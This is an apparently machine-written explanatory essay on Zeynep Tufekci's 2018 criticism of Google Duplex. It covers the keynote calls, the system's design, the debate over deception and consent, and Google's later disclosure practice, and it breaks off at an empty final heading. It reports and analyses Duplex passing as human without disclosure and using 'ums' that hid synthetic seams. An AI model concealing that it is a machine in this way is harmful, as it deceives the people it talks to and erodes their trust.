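# Zeynep Tufekci's "horrifying" verdict on Google's Duplex demo (May 2018)

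## The demonstration and how Duplex came to sound human

Google Duplex is a computer system that phones businesses and holds a spoken conversation about a narrow task, such as booking a table or a haircut. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, introduced it on 8 May 2018 in his keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, where he played recordings of two calls. The voice sounded human, hesitated with "um" and "uh", and never told the people who answered that they were talking to a machine. Many listeners admired the engineering, but others objected that Google had deceived the people on the line. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" in one of the most widely quoted objections.

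### The two calls

Pichai presented Duplex as a help to small businesses. According to the keynote transcript in The Singju Post, he said that 60% of small businesses in the United States had no online booking system, so customers had to call them. In his example, a user asks Google's voice assistant, the Google Assistant, for a haircut between 10 and noon, and it phones the salon in the background. He said beforehand that the call would be to "a real salon" and afterwards that it had been real.

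In the first recording, a female voice asked a hair salon for a woman's haircut "for a client", said "um", and gave the date, 3 May. When the receptionist asked for a second to look, the voice answered "mm-hmm" and the audience of 7,000 laughed, according to the South China Morning Post's *Listen to Google's virtual assistant making a creepily lifelike phone call*. The salon had nothing free at noon, and after a little negotiation they settled on 10 o'clock. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported cheers during the call.

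Pichai played the second call because it went less smoothly. A male voice asked a restaurant for a table on Wednesday the 7th. In the transcript printed in the World Economic Forum's *Google's AI can make appointments for you just like a person* (2018), the woman who answered mistook the date for the size of the party and asked whether the booking was for seven people. "Um, it's for 4 people," the voice replied. She explained that the restaurant took reservations only for five or more, and that a party of four could come without one. The voice asked how long the wait usually was, heard that the restaurant would not be busy, and closed with "Oooh, I gotcha. Thanks". The call ended sensibly without a booking, and Pichai cited the question about waiting times as evidence that the software could follow a conversation when it didn't go as expected.

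Duplex did not say in either call that it was a machine. The closest it came was the phrase "for a client", which a human assistant would also use. In a blog post the same day, *Google Duplex*, the Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) called transparency "a key part" of a good experience and wrote that the company would experiment with the right approach. Google made a firm commitment to disclosure two days later.

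When NPR quoted Tufekci in WGLT's *Google's New Voice Bot Sounds, Um, Maybe Too Real* (2018), it identified her as a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who studied the social effects of technology. Reporters probably picked her out because she had expertise in the subject and had criticized the missing disclosure, the added "ums" and the cheering audience in one short statement.

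### From sound to reply

The engineers' own post is the main source on what the "ums" did inside the system, which partly determines whether they were there to deceive. In each turn of a call, speech recognition software turned the sound on the line into text, a neural network produced a reply as text, and speech synthesis software read the reply aloud.

The middle stage was the core of Duplex. Leviathan and Matias describe it as a recurrent neural network, a type of network suited to signals that unfold over time. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* that such a network analyses a small slice of the signal, perhaps 10 or 20 milliseconds, and uses the result to analyse the next slice, so that information accumulates. Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations.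 During a call, its inputs were the recognized text, features of the audio, the conversation history, and details of the errand, such as the service the customer wanted or the time of day.

The network needed all of this because telephone speech is hard to interpret. People talk faster and less clearly to one another than to a machine, and phone lines are noisy, so speech recognition gets more words wrong. Even a perfect transcript can be ambiguous. Leviathan and Matias give the example of "Ok for 4", which in a restaurant booking can mean four people or four o'clock, and the words that show which is meant may come several sentences earlier.

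Google made the problem manageable by limiting Duplex to what its engineers call closed domains, subjects narrow enough to explore exhaustively. It could not hold a general conversation. In 2018 its domains were restaurant reservations, hair appointments and business hours. Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People, but I Can't Wait for It* pointed out that the system could anticipate a restaurant's question about party size or a salon's question about a man's or a woman's cut, but could not call a dentist, a nail salon or an airline. On stage, Pichai had spoken of parents using it to get a doctor's appointment for a sick child, which was also outside its range. Google trained Duplex's understanding of each task separately, but used the same pool of conversations for all of them. When the engineers added a new domain, experienced operators listened to live calls and corrected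 the system as it went, until it performed well enough for them to stop.

Human operators also backed up the finished system. Duplex monitored its own calls and alerted an operator to take over when it detected that it could not complete the task. Lauren Goode of Wired encountered this in June 2018, when Google let journalists play the part of restaurant staff. In the passage of her report that the technology blogger John Gruber (2018) reproduced, she asked the caller about allergies and high chairs and refused it a table at 7:30. It repeated "7:30", and then another voice came on and finished the booking. Goode assumed that the second voice was also synthetic, but it belonged to a person. Her mistake suggests how human Duplex sounded, since she knew what she was testing and still could not hear where the machine stopped.

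### Where the "ums" came from

Linguists call hesitation sounds such as "um", "uh" and "hmm" disfluencies. Leviathan and Matias say Duplex produced them in two circumstances, which have quite different implications.

One reason Duplex said "uh" was the way its voice was made. Duplex combined two kinds of speech synthesis. The older kind, concatenative synthesis, strings together pieces of recorded human speech. Pichai described the Assistant's existing voice this way, as months of studio recordings from one woman that Google had "stitched" together. The newer kind, which used Google's Tacotron and WaveNet models, generates the sound itself and gives finer control over intonation. In concatenative synthesis, the tone can change abruptly where two neighbouring pieces differ widely, so Google's system put a disfluency such as "uh" at those points. The change then sounds like a speaker who has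 paused and started again.

The system also said "hmm" when it added a wait before a reply, which let the person on the line know that an answer was coming. Google borrowed this convention from human speech. The psychologists Herb Clark and Jean Fox Tree, quoted in Language Log's *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, have argued that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words that announce a delay, a short one for "uh" and a longer one for "um". A disfluency used this way accurately tells the listener that the caller needs a moment. One used to cover a seam doesn't tell the listener anything, and it removes one of the few clues that might have revealed a synthetic voice. The engineers may well have wanted only smooth conversation in both cases, but covering a seam achieves it by concealment.

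Google's stated evidence for the practice was that conversations with disfluencies sounded "more familiar and natural" in its user studies. Leviathan and Matias give no figures and do not describe the studies. In June, Scott Huffman, the vice president of engineering for the Google Assistant, played reporters a recording of an early prototype, a computerized male voice with a British accent that tried to book a table for four and broke an awkward silence with an ill-timed "Hello". According to the Associated Press report *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018), Huffman said that people became uncomfortable and hung up on the prototype, and that the success rate rose with every step towards a more natural sound. That is a practical reason for a humanlike voice, but it does not show how much the "ums" contributed, because the team was changing many things at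 once.

Huffman also described a social use for fillers. He told a reporter whose article appeared on Happy Ghana that an "um" is a polite way to signal that the other person has got something wrong. In the restaurant call, for example, Duplex says "um" before correcting seven people to four. Baumann was less impressed. He thought Duplex was probably just putting fillers in reasonable places, without any strategy, and he missed hearing the "uh-huh" that a human listener murmurs while the other person is still talking. The "mm-hmm" that amused the I/O audience was only a reply to a request to wait.

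Timing mattered as much as the sounds. People expect an immediate answer to a simple "hello?", and Baumann noted that callers who wait too long start to repeat themselves. When Duplex detected that it needed to answer quickly, it switched to faster but less reliable models, for instance to recognize words or judge whether the speaker had finished. In extreme cases it relied on a rough approximation instead of waiting for the main neural network, which brought the response time below 100 milliseconds. These replies were usually more hesitant, like those of a person who has only half understood. An instant reply to a really complex sentence seemed unnatural, so the engineers made the system pause longer than it needed to.

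One exchange from the salon call illustrates these stages, although linking it to them is an inference from Google's general description. Duplex had asked for noon, and the receptionist said the closest opening was at 1:15. Speech recognition turned her answer into text. The network then had to combine that text with the earlier request and the customer's instructions, which in Pichai's example allowed any time from 10 to noon. Because 1:15 fell outside that window, Duplex asked, "Do you have anything between 10 A.M. and, uh, 12 P.M.?"

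The synthesis stage then had to speak two clock times in one sentence, and the "uh" came at this point. Greenemeier's *Scientific American* podcast, *Google's AI Assistant Does Your Talk Tasks*, advised listeners to compare the two times, because the voice pronounces "10 A.M." and "12 P.M." in distinctly different tones, like a recorded message with the number of minutes dropped in. An "uh" at exactly that point is what one would expect if the software was hiding a mismatch between pieces of sound. The receptionist carried straight on. Tracy's *Google introduces 'Duplex' AI that makes calls, reserves appointments* gives a longer transcript, in which the receptionist said that it depended on the service and the voice answered that the client wanted just a woman's haircut "for now". The network had the type of service from the start of the call.

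### Doubts about the recordings

Some observers doubted Google's account of the calls. Natale (2021), in *Deceitful Media*, lists two complaints against the demonstration, deception and inauthenticity, but these conflict. If the salon's receptionist knew about the call in advance, Google had misled its audience but not her.

On 17 May, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) gave reasons to be suspicious of the demo. Neither business in the recordings gave its name when answering, whereas all of the more than two dozen salons and restaurants Axios called did so immediately. Neither recording had audible background noise, and neither business asked for a phone number or other contact details. Axios asked Google to name the businesses, offering to keep the names secret, and asked whether anyone had edited the recordings. Google declined to name the businesses and did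 not answer the question about editing.

A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Google had edited some recordings to protect the identity of the businesses (*Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*). In June Nick Fox, a Google vice president who worked on the Assistant, said on the record that the stage calls were real and that the company had cut out personal information, including the restaurant's name and the caller's phone number. His account explains the missing names fairly well and may also explain the missing contact details. It does not explain the lack of background noise, but some businesses Axios called had no audible background noise either.

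Meanwhile, bloggers and reporters had identified one of the restaurants that Duplex had called as Hong's Gourmet in Saratoga, California. Google's blog post included a photograph of two engineers eating a meal that Duplex had booked, and Gruber (2018) says his Twitter followers identified the place in 22 minutes from a neighbouring restaurant's sign reflected in a picture frame. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* reports that staff there confirmed the call and said Google had given them no warning. PhoneArena took this to be the restaurant from the keynote, which seems to be a mistake, because the keynote call ended without a reservation. The staff's account does establish that Google tested Duplex on at least one business whose staff did not know what was calling.

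The June sessions removed most of the remaining doubt about the technology. Reporters answered live calls, and Ron Amadeo of Ars Technica, whom Gruber quotes, found that Duplex worked flawlessly as long as the call was about a restaurant reservation.

The linguist Mark Liberman, who had worked on speech synthesis in industry, wrote in Language Log's *World disfluencies* that he expected the stage recordings to be genuine but unusually successful. Huffman came close to agreeing when he conceded that the keynote "maybe made it look a little too polished". Google said Duplex completed four in five calls without human help. When the New York Times tested the service a year later, people handled three of the four successful bookings, according to SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls*. The two figures measure different things, because Google sometimes had a person place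 the call from the outset, for example when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations.

The most important question for the charge of deception is whether the salon and the restaurant in the two keynote calls knew they were speaking to a machine, and that is still unknown. Google had not said when Bloomberg reported on the affair later in May. Both conversations sound as though the staff did not know, and the experience of Hong's Gourmet makes that more likely.

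## What Tufekci argued and how others answered

Tufekci posted her verdict on Twitter on 9 May 2018, the day after the keynote. *Google’s assistant app is becoming convincingly human but some humans aren’t convinced* (Black, 2018) reproduces the tweet, which NPR and Fortune also quoted. She described the Google Assistant as "pretending to be human" without disclosing that it was a bot, and as adding "ummm" and "aaah" "to deceive the human on the other end", all "with the room cheering it". She then called all of this "horrifying" and wrote that "Silicon Valley is ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing."

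In a second, more constructive tweet, which WGLT quotes, Tufekci wrote that as digital technologies get better at "doing human things", the priority should be to protect people, "delineate humans and machines" and establish "reliable signals of each". She added "see 2016" and called the demonstration deliberate deception and "Not okay". In Scientific American's *Google’s Duplex AI Scares Some People*, the columnist David Pogue quotes a third tweet: "This is horrible and so obviously wrong".

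Some readers encountered these remarks presented as an objection to realistic synthetic speech in general. The BBC reported that she had called the idea of mimicking human speech so realistically "horrible and obviously wrong", and the neurologist Steven Novella responded to her based on that report. The "this" in her third tweet could refer to realistic synthetic speech in general. In the two longer tweets, she objected more narrowly to a company using a realistic voice without disclosure, and she assumed that machines would keep improving at human tasks.

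### Passing as human

The charge that Duplex passed as human without saying otherwise is the easiest to support, since Duplex never says it is a machine in either recording. A commenter on The Loop's *Should our machines sound human?* (2018) defended it, arguing that the voice in the salon call did identify itself as an assistant and that a business gaining a customer has little reason to care whether the assistant is a person.

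If deception means causing a false belief, Duplex deceived the staff in both calls, provided that nobody had warned them. It told no lie, since it was booking "for a client" as it said, but a receptionist who hears a human-sounding voice hesitate over a client's haircut will naturally assume that a person is speaking. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, describe this kind of concealment as passively letting people think they are dealing with another human.

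Natale applies the word much more widely, arguing that Siri, Alexa and the Google Assistant all "mobilize deception" to manage their exchanges with users. That would make Duplex an unusually vivid case of something common. However, people who talk to Siri have bought the phone and know what is answering them, while the receptionist took a call without knowing that a machine had made it.

### The "ums" and Google's intentions

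Tufekci's second charge, that Google added the hesitations in order to deceive, is about motive and is harder to establish. Leviathan and Matias said they built the system to sound natural "to make the conversation experience comfortable". Huffman, the Assistant's head of engineering, denied the charge in terms close to hers. "We’re not trying to impersonate people with this," he said, according to Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*.

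Thomas King, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute's Digital Ethics Lab, told TechCrunch, in remarks that Black reprints, that Google's experiments appeared "to have been designed to deceive" because their main hypothesis was whether people could distinguish the system from a real person. He did not see why Google had tested that instead of the user's experience. His description does not match what Google published, since the user studies in the engineers' post were about how familiar and natural a conversation felt. But the engineers said so little about those studies that nobody outside the company could determine whether he was right.

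Duplex's natural voice may also have put people at ease by deceiving them. A receptionist might be comfortable with the voice because it is easy to follow, or because she believes she is talking to a person. Google's later tests favour the first explanation. Pogue reported in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* that Duplex began its calls that summer by announcing itself, yet still said "um". An "um" can hardly hide a machine after that announcement, so Google evidently thought the sounds had some other use. The hang-ups that Huffman blamed on the early robotic prototype favour the second explanation. People who hang up on a robotic voice may think it is a robocall, in which case a human voice keeps them on the line partly by hiding that a machine is calling.

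Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues sided with Tufekci, writing that a machine would not ordinarily hesitate "except to trick conversation partners" into thinking it human. That is too strong, because the engineers had already given two other reasons for the hesitations, to signal a delay and to smooth over joins in the synthetic voice. Bill Noble made a more useful distinction in his blog post *What's the big deal about Google Duplex?* He wrote that he wouldn't mind the hesitations if he knew he was talking to a computer, but that being manipulated by them into believing an AI was human felt like "an especially harsh betrayal". On his view, the wrong is the failure to disclose, and the "ums" make it worse.

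King also made the more cautious argument that a company that fails to prevent deception is at least negligent. This is the better criticism because it doesn't depend on knowing what anyone at Google intended. The engineers had worked hard to make the voice sound human, so they could easily have foreseen that people would mistake it for a person.

### "Has not learned a thing"

The only evidence in the tweet for Tufekci's verdict on Silicon Valley is the cheering, which is weak evidence, partly because one audience is a small sample of an industry. TechCentral described the audience as software coders, who had technical reasons to be impressed. The Loop attributed the applause partly to how convincingly the bot had portrayed a human. That is plausible, but a developer can admire an imitation without wanting it to fool anyone.

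In *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*, Meyer (2018) found it deeply concerning that Google had shown its technical advances without the safeguards that people would want. Writing a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data on Facebook users had reached a political consultancy, he argued that large technology companies could not take trust for granted.

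Google had thought about disclosure before the outcry. The journalist Dieter Bohn said on Twitter that the company had told him the previous day that it believed disclosure was necessary but did not yet know the best way to do it. Matias, one of the two engineers behind the blog post, told CNET that the software would probably tell people they were talking to a virtual assistant. So it is not literally true that Google had learned nothing, but the keynote is harder to excuse in one respect, because the company knew of the problem and still presented two calls without disclosure. The Loop's writer, who did not regard Google as a bad actor, said the ethical questions belonged in the lead-up to the demo. Noble was more suspicious. He thought that a company that gives its own answer at a product launch gets to set the terms of the argument, and that Google was waiting to see what it could get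 away with, though he had no direct evidence of such a plan.

In Frontline's *Zeynep Tufekci*, an interview about Facebook on 22 May, two weeks after the keynote, Tufekci explained what she thought the industry had failed to learn. She said that technology companies were really in "the people business" but kept hiring as if they were not. They were full of optimists, she said, and she had been telling friends inside them to set up "paranoia teams" to think about what could go wrong. The people who already thought this way worked in security, and they "don't run the place". She did not mention Duplex, but her criticism fits it. Someone whose job was to imagine the call from the receptionist's side would probably have raised the objection before the keynote.

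Tufekci did not explain "see 2016", but the most likely reading, given the same interview, is the American presidential election of that year and the false stories that spread on social media during it. She told Frontline that everyone focused on Russia's part in this, which she considered "kind of a rounding error" beside the much larger amount of other misinformation that Facebook had left unchecked. If that is what she meant, the parallel with Duplex is loose. People wrote much of the false news of 2016, some for ideological reasons and some for advertising money, and the trouble was not that readers mistook machines for humans. In both cases, though, a technology company had weakened the cues people use to judge what is real and had not prepared for the consequences.

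### Whether it did any harm

Novella (2018), in *AI Accurately Mimicking Humans*, disagreed that Duplex was obviously wrong. He put "deceive" in quotation marks because he believed Google wanted people to feel comfortable, as it said, and he saw no selfish or nefarious purpose. He compared the outcry to earlier reactions to in vitro fertilization and genetically modified organisms, when people recoiled from something that seemed unnatural.

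That may well account for much of the talk of creepiness, but it fits Tufekci less well. She told Frontline that she had been programming since she was a child and loved the technology. Telling people that a machine is calling would not change the technology. Novella did not really disagree about this remedy, since he saw no downside to requiring full disclosure for now.

He supposed that he wouldn't care what had been on the other end if a call went smoothly, but that if it went badly he might feel cheated of the patience he had shown to "inefficient code". He thought robocalls are so irritating partly because a machine can make thousands of calls without taking up any caller's time, while each person who answers gives up some of theirs. He also suggested that an undisclosed machine breaks an unspoken social contract. These are real drawbacks, but the salon gave only a minute or so of courtesy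 and got a booking in return.

Pogue answered that people would get used to it. They had once feared the car, the aeroplane and the microwave oven, he wrote, and receptionists would become as accustomed to Duplex as everyone else had to Siri and automated telephone menus. He was probably right about a Duplex that announces itself. But Siri and telephone menus are poor precedents for the version in the keynote, because nobody mistakes them for people. People would adapt to machines that pass as human by no longer assuming that a human-sounding voice belongs to a person, which is what critics feared. Bridget Carey, a technology reporter whose tweets appear in Kottke (2018), *Should our machines sound human?*, asked how people could know what to believe if they could no longer trust their ears.

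Pogue also thought the fear of scammers was overblown, because a system with such narrow tasks could not call "voters or potential customers". That was a fair description of Duplex in 2018 but not of the systems that followed. Tufekci's research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, now describes large language models as "speaking machines" whose language is nearly, and sometimes completely, indistinguishable from human language. A reader of The Loop made a stronger argument for calm. He pointed out that fraudsters already used recordings and people reading from scripts, and that his wife had recently had a call claiming her immigration status was at risk. He thought the answer was to teach people not to give out personal details by phone, whoever or whatever was calling.

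If the only harm is what the receptionist lost, Novella and Pogue have the stronger argument. Tufekci's argument depends on what happens to trust when such calls become common, and nobody could judge that from two recordings.

### Consent

In the tweets that NPR, Pogue and Black quote, Tufekci writes about deception and does not mention consent. In Black's paraphrase, her concern is that a clear line between humans and AI protects people's trust. Many accounts treat the episode as a dispute about informed consent, but that argument came from Anil Dash, an entrepreneur and writer. He tweeted that any interaction with a technology company's products must take place "within a context of informed consent", and that Duplex failed this test by design, which he called "an unfixable flaw". NPR introduced his tweet directly after Tufekci's with the words "Anil Dash agreed", which makes the two arguments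 easy to confuse.

The two complaints call for different remedies. A caller that says it is a machine is no longer deceiving anyone about that. Consent also requires that the person can refuse and knows the other facts that matter to her decision. Another of The Loop's readers listed some of them: whether Google would record the call or reuse the voice data, and whether the machine represented only the customer. By this standard, a single sentence of disclosure might not be enough. Even so, "unfixable" was an exaggeration, because nothing in Duplex's design prevented it from giving these facts at the start of a call and letting the other person hang up.

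Google had also been testing an unfinished system on members of the public, which raised a question of research ethics. When Scientific American interviewed the speech researcher Baumann about the ethics of conversational AI, he himself asked whether Google should have tested Duplex on people who did not know what they were talking to. He answered "I don't know", though he saw clear ethical implications.

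In an experiment on cooperation, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that a machine worked better when people took it for a human. Some people might therefore be willing to let machines deceive them. The researchers hold that this choice must lie with the people who deal with the machine, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People could therefore give permission only by agreeing in advance to a general policy that lets machines deceive them in certain circumstances.

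The paper cites orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen as evidence that such a policy is conceivable. The jury agrees not to know who is playing, and makes better choices. The paper concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a screen serves fairness as well as efficiency, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine, and concealing one may conflict with respect for the person it talks to. Another difference is that jurors know what the screen hides from them, but a receptionist in May 2018 had no idea that anything was being concealed.

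A policy could apply to only part of the public. A restaurant, for example, could agree to accept automated calls without being told which ones they were. Google came close to this in its summer tests, which included only businesses that knew they were taking part, although those calls also carried a disclosure. Even if an owner agreed, the employee who answers the phone might not have. The argument doesn't justify the keynote calls, because no such policy existed in 2018 for anyone to accept.

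In a June 2026 lecture, Tufekci criticized the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for reducing a massive public problem to a flawed system of individual consent, according to Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026). The lecture doesn't show what she thought in 2018, but it is consistent with her tweets from that time, in which she called for reliable signals but not for consent.

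### Reliable signals

Tufekci wanted "reliable signals of each", so that people could recognize both machines and one another. Most people who took up the idea in 2018 considered only how to recognize machines. Travis Korte, whom Kottke quotes, compared a signal for machines to the smell that gas companies add to odourless natural gas. Stewart Brand, the writer and founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, agreed that a synthetic voice should sound synthetic, because successful spoofing of any kind "destroys trust". The physicist David Deutsch replied, "Maybe. *But not AGI*", meaning artificial general intelligence. Kottke guessed that Deutsch meant machines advanced enough to decide for themselves how to sound.

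Korte's comparison to a gas additive shows both the appeal and the limits of the idea. The additive works because a few suppliers put it in all the gas. A rule that machines must sound like machines would bind Google, but fraudsters would ignore it. The rule might even help them, because people who expected every machine to sound synthetic would be quicker to trust one that didn't.

Tufekci wrote about the wider harm done by fakery in a 2019 essay for Wired, *The Internet Has Made Dupes—and Cynics—of Us All*. In the passages that Boing Boing quotes, she compares the internet to a low-trust society, where "You expect to be cheated, often without recourse." Markets work badly there, credit is hard to get and paying in advance is risky. People may come to welcome an authoritarian ruler who imposes order, and she saw Apple, Facebook and Google sometimes playing that part online. They drive out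 some of the cheats, and the public cheers, but someone they punish by mistake may have nowhere to appeal. The essay gives a reason for alarm that is missing from her tweets, which is that even deceptions that may do their victims little harm make people suspicious of honest people too.

Her statements on AI since 2025 extend this to how people prove things to one another. In a lecture at MIT, she said that cars had beaten horses because they were "so much more easily available", not because they were faster, according to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025). She developed the point on 2 December 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where her audience numbered nearly 10,000 according to AI and Society Lab at Princeton's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). In her abstract, NeurIPS's *Are We Having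 the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that societies treat the difficulty of producing something as proof of effort or sincerity, and that a technology that makes it easy destroys the proof. She wrote that existing AI is already good enough to destroy proofs of accuracy, effort, authenticity, sincerity "and even humanity".

One of The Loop's readers had given an example in 2018. American legislators give more weight to a phone call than to a form letter, he wrote, because calling takes more trouble. Someone with a system like Duplex could place thousands of calls with slightly different scripts, each sounding like a committed voter. Legislators could then no longer judge voters' commitment from their calls, even if no single call deceived anyone about anything important. Google saw the same change as a benefit. Rishi Chandra, a vice president at the company, told Pogue that only a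 small number of people had personal assistants to make their calls, and asked whether Google could "make that accessible to everyone". Both predictions assume that calls become easier to place, and both could prove correct.

The demand for a mark of humanity has proved harder to meet. In her 2026 lecture, Tufekci raised the possibility that people would have to prove they are human with iris scans or other biometrics. A handful of technology companies would then hold the records of billions of people, which she considered a dangerous concentration of power. The Wired essay raised the same problem, since only the platforms were in a position to enforce rules. Less intrusive tests can also harm people. The digital rights group EFF says that systems for detecting bots by their typing or mouse movements can misclassify people who dictate their text because of a disability, and that websites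 often block people who use privacy tools. Such tests also don't work well for what EFF calls a centaur, a human and a machine working as a team. Duplex itself was sometimes a centaur, when an operator took over a call that the software had begun.

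## Google's promise to disclose, its practice and the law

### How the promise took shape

Google's promise became more specific over about ten days in May 2018. On the day of the keynote, Leviathan and Matias wrote in their blog post, "We want to be clear about the intent of the call". That sentence covers the purpose of a call but not whether the caller is a machine, and Duplex had arguably already met that standard in the salon recording by asking for a haircut.

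Matias went further when he told CNET that the software would likely identify itself. In the interview, which is still available as CBS News' *Google's Duplex could make Assistant the most lifelike AI yet*, he added, "We believe it's right to do this with transparency." He said this a few days before the conference, before anyone outside Google had a chance to complain. Fox, who was also at the interview, conceded that the company did not "quite know all the answers".

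Google had had some time to look for them. In a recording the two men played for CNET's reporter, Duplex books a table without identifying itself, and the restaurant employee repeats the date as "Friday November third". That date had last fallen on a Friday in 2017, so Google was probably making undisclosed calls at least six months before the keynote.

On 10 May, after Tufekci and others had objected, Google told CNET that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". Zeman (2018), in *Google's AI-Powered Duplex Will Identify Itself as a Bot*, reproduces the statement, in which Google also said it had called transparency important "from the beginning". The commitment was vague. Montgomery, in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, asked whether Google meant telling people that an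 AI was calling, that it might be recording them, or something else. Google declined to elaborate, and a spokesperson said the company did not yet know how the disclosure would sound and would need to test how users responded.

Executives supplied the missing details at a staff meeting in mid-May. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Duplex would identify itself as the Google Assistant and, in certain jurisdictions, say it was recording the call. The executives assured employees that the team had been thinking about disclosure and ethics long before the keynote.

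The CNET interview partly supports them, since it shows Google was leaning towards disclosure before the outcry. But "likely" is weaker than a promise, and Google made the promise only after two days of criticism. When Montgomery asked whether the promise was a response to the backlash, the spokesperson only pointed back to the statement's line about valuing "the discussion around Google Duplex".

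Huffman and Fox were more forthcoming in June. They told the Washington Post that they chose upfront disclosure after experts argued that nobody should have to talk to a bot without first agreeing to it. The article, which ran in the Daily Herald as *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot*, does not name the experts or give the date of their objection. Outside criticism probably led Google to promise a feature it was already likely to include, and may have moved the disclosure to the start of the call. There is no evidence that Tufekci's thread in particular had either effect, and the experts' concern about consent was closer to Dash's complaint than to hers.

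### What Duplex told people

In the press trials that summer, Duplex did disclose at the start of calls that it was automated, although its wording varied. At a hummus restaurant near Google's headquarters, it told the Post's reporter, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." At a Thai restaurant in Manhattan, Popular Science's reporter heard a similar opening and then asked whether the caller was a human or a computer. The voice answered that it was an automated Google service calling for a client.

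A listener could still miss the disclosure. When the Post's reporter heard the words "automated booking service", he or she asked, "What's that?" Duplex did not register the question and continued with its request. When the reporter repeated it more loudly, Duplex said only that it was making a reservation for a client. It had a clear answer to "Are you a robot?", but a busy receptionist who had missed the first sentence might not think to ask.

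The same reporter asked Huffman why Google had not made the voice sound robotic instead, which would have been less likely to deceive people. He replied that Google could either sound like a robot and be treated like one, or disclose that it was a robot and "fit into people's workflows". Google preferred the second. This met only part of Tufekci's demand for reliable signals, because it relied entirely on one spoken sentence and left the voice as misleading as before.

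The sentence became less reliable when Google began releasing the service in November 2018. VentureBeat recorded a call in which the caller said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded", and never mentioned automation. This looked like a broken promise until The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* (2018) reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that a human operator had made the call. Google considered "from Google" a sufficient introduction for a person. That is reasonable if each call is taken separately, but a restaurant could not know that the missing word "automated" meant a human was speaking. The Verge's own reporter could hardly tell the recording from Google's examples of the machine.

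The same confusion produced a more damaging story the following year. The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes a call to Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, from a man with an Irish accent who wanted a table for two. The restaurant's caller ID read "Google Assistant", so the waiter had good reason to wonder whether the caller was a robot. When asked, the man said, "No, I’m not a robot," and laughed. Google later confirmed that he was a person working in a call centre.

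Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) wrongly attributes the man's words in this call to Duplex. It presents Duplex as claiming Irish heritage and denying that it was a robot, and treats the exchange as evidence that "the deception seemed to run deeper". Because a man gave the answer, it was neither a lie nor a breach of Google's promise. From a machine, it would have been both, and so much worse than the silence in the keynote calls.

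Google told the newspaper that a person started about 25% of Duplex calls at the time, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the software started. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of calls. In the only booking that the software made for the newspaper, at a Korean restaurant, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, as promised. The manager said it was "like a real person talking", though he had known about the test in advance. Most if not all of the restaurant employees The Verge spoke to that month found the calls unmistakably human.

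Google was meanwhile making Duplex much more widely available. Fortune (2019) reported in March that it worked on Android phones and iPhones in all but seven US states, and that businesses could opt out. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) found that the setting allowing the calls seemed to be switched on by default for both existing and new businesses. This fell well short of the prior consent that the experts had apparently urged on Huffman and Fox, because owners who had never opened the settings page had not agreed to the calls. Duplex went on to complete more than a million bookings, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*.

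### Google's calls in 2025 and 2026

Duplex still exists under other names. On 20 November 2026 Matias, Leviathan and a colleague wrote on Google's research blog that the technology had been working behind the scenes in many products. They said its abilities were now part of Tasks in Gemini, which runs errands for users of Google's Gemini assistant.

Upfront disclosure has become standard in these products. When Google tested Ask for Me, which phones businesses with a customer's questions, the company told The Decoder that the system identified itself as automated at the start of each call. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reports that Google's calling feature in Search makes a similar announcement and adds that it is speaking on behalf of a user.

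The fullest disclosure comes from Call for Me, a feature Google began releasing for its Pixel 11 phone in September 2026. Blake (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*, describes the feature based on Google's support page. Gemini begins by saying that it is an AI assistant, names the user it is calling for and says that it is recording. The user can listen in and take over, in which case Gemini announces the change before it leaves the call. That announcement fixes a weakness of the 2018 system, in which an operator could replace the software without the other person noticing.

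Tasks in Gemini became able to call businesses in November 2026. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, gave the example of having it phone two car dealerships at once to book a service appointment. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Gemini disclosed right away that it was an AI and that businesses can opt out at any time. The evidence for all these newer features is Google's own account, whereas reporters heard the wording of 2018 and 2019 themselves.

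Opting out has become easier. According to Google's help page on calls for customers, whoever answers can say "Please stop calling my business", and the owner can also change a setting in the business's profile. A receptionist no longer has to rely on her employer to find the right page. But The Decoder pointed out that opting out could put a business at a disadvantage if the technology catches on, because customers who rely on the assistant would presumably go elsewhere.

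### Proposed rules

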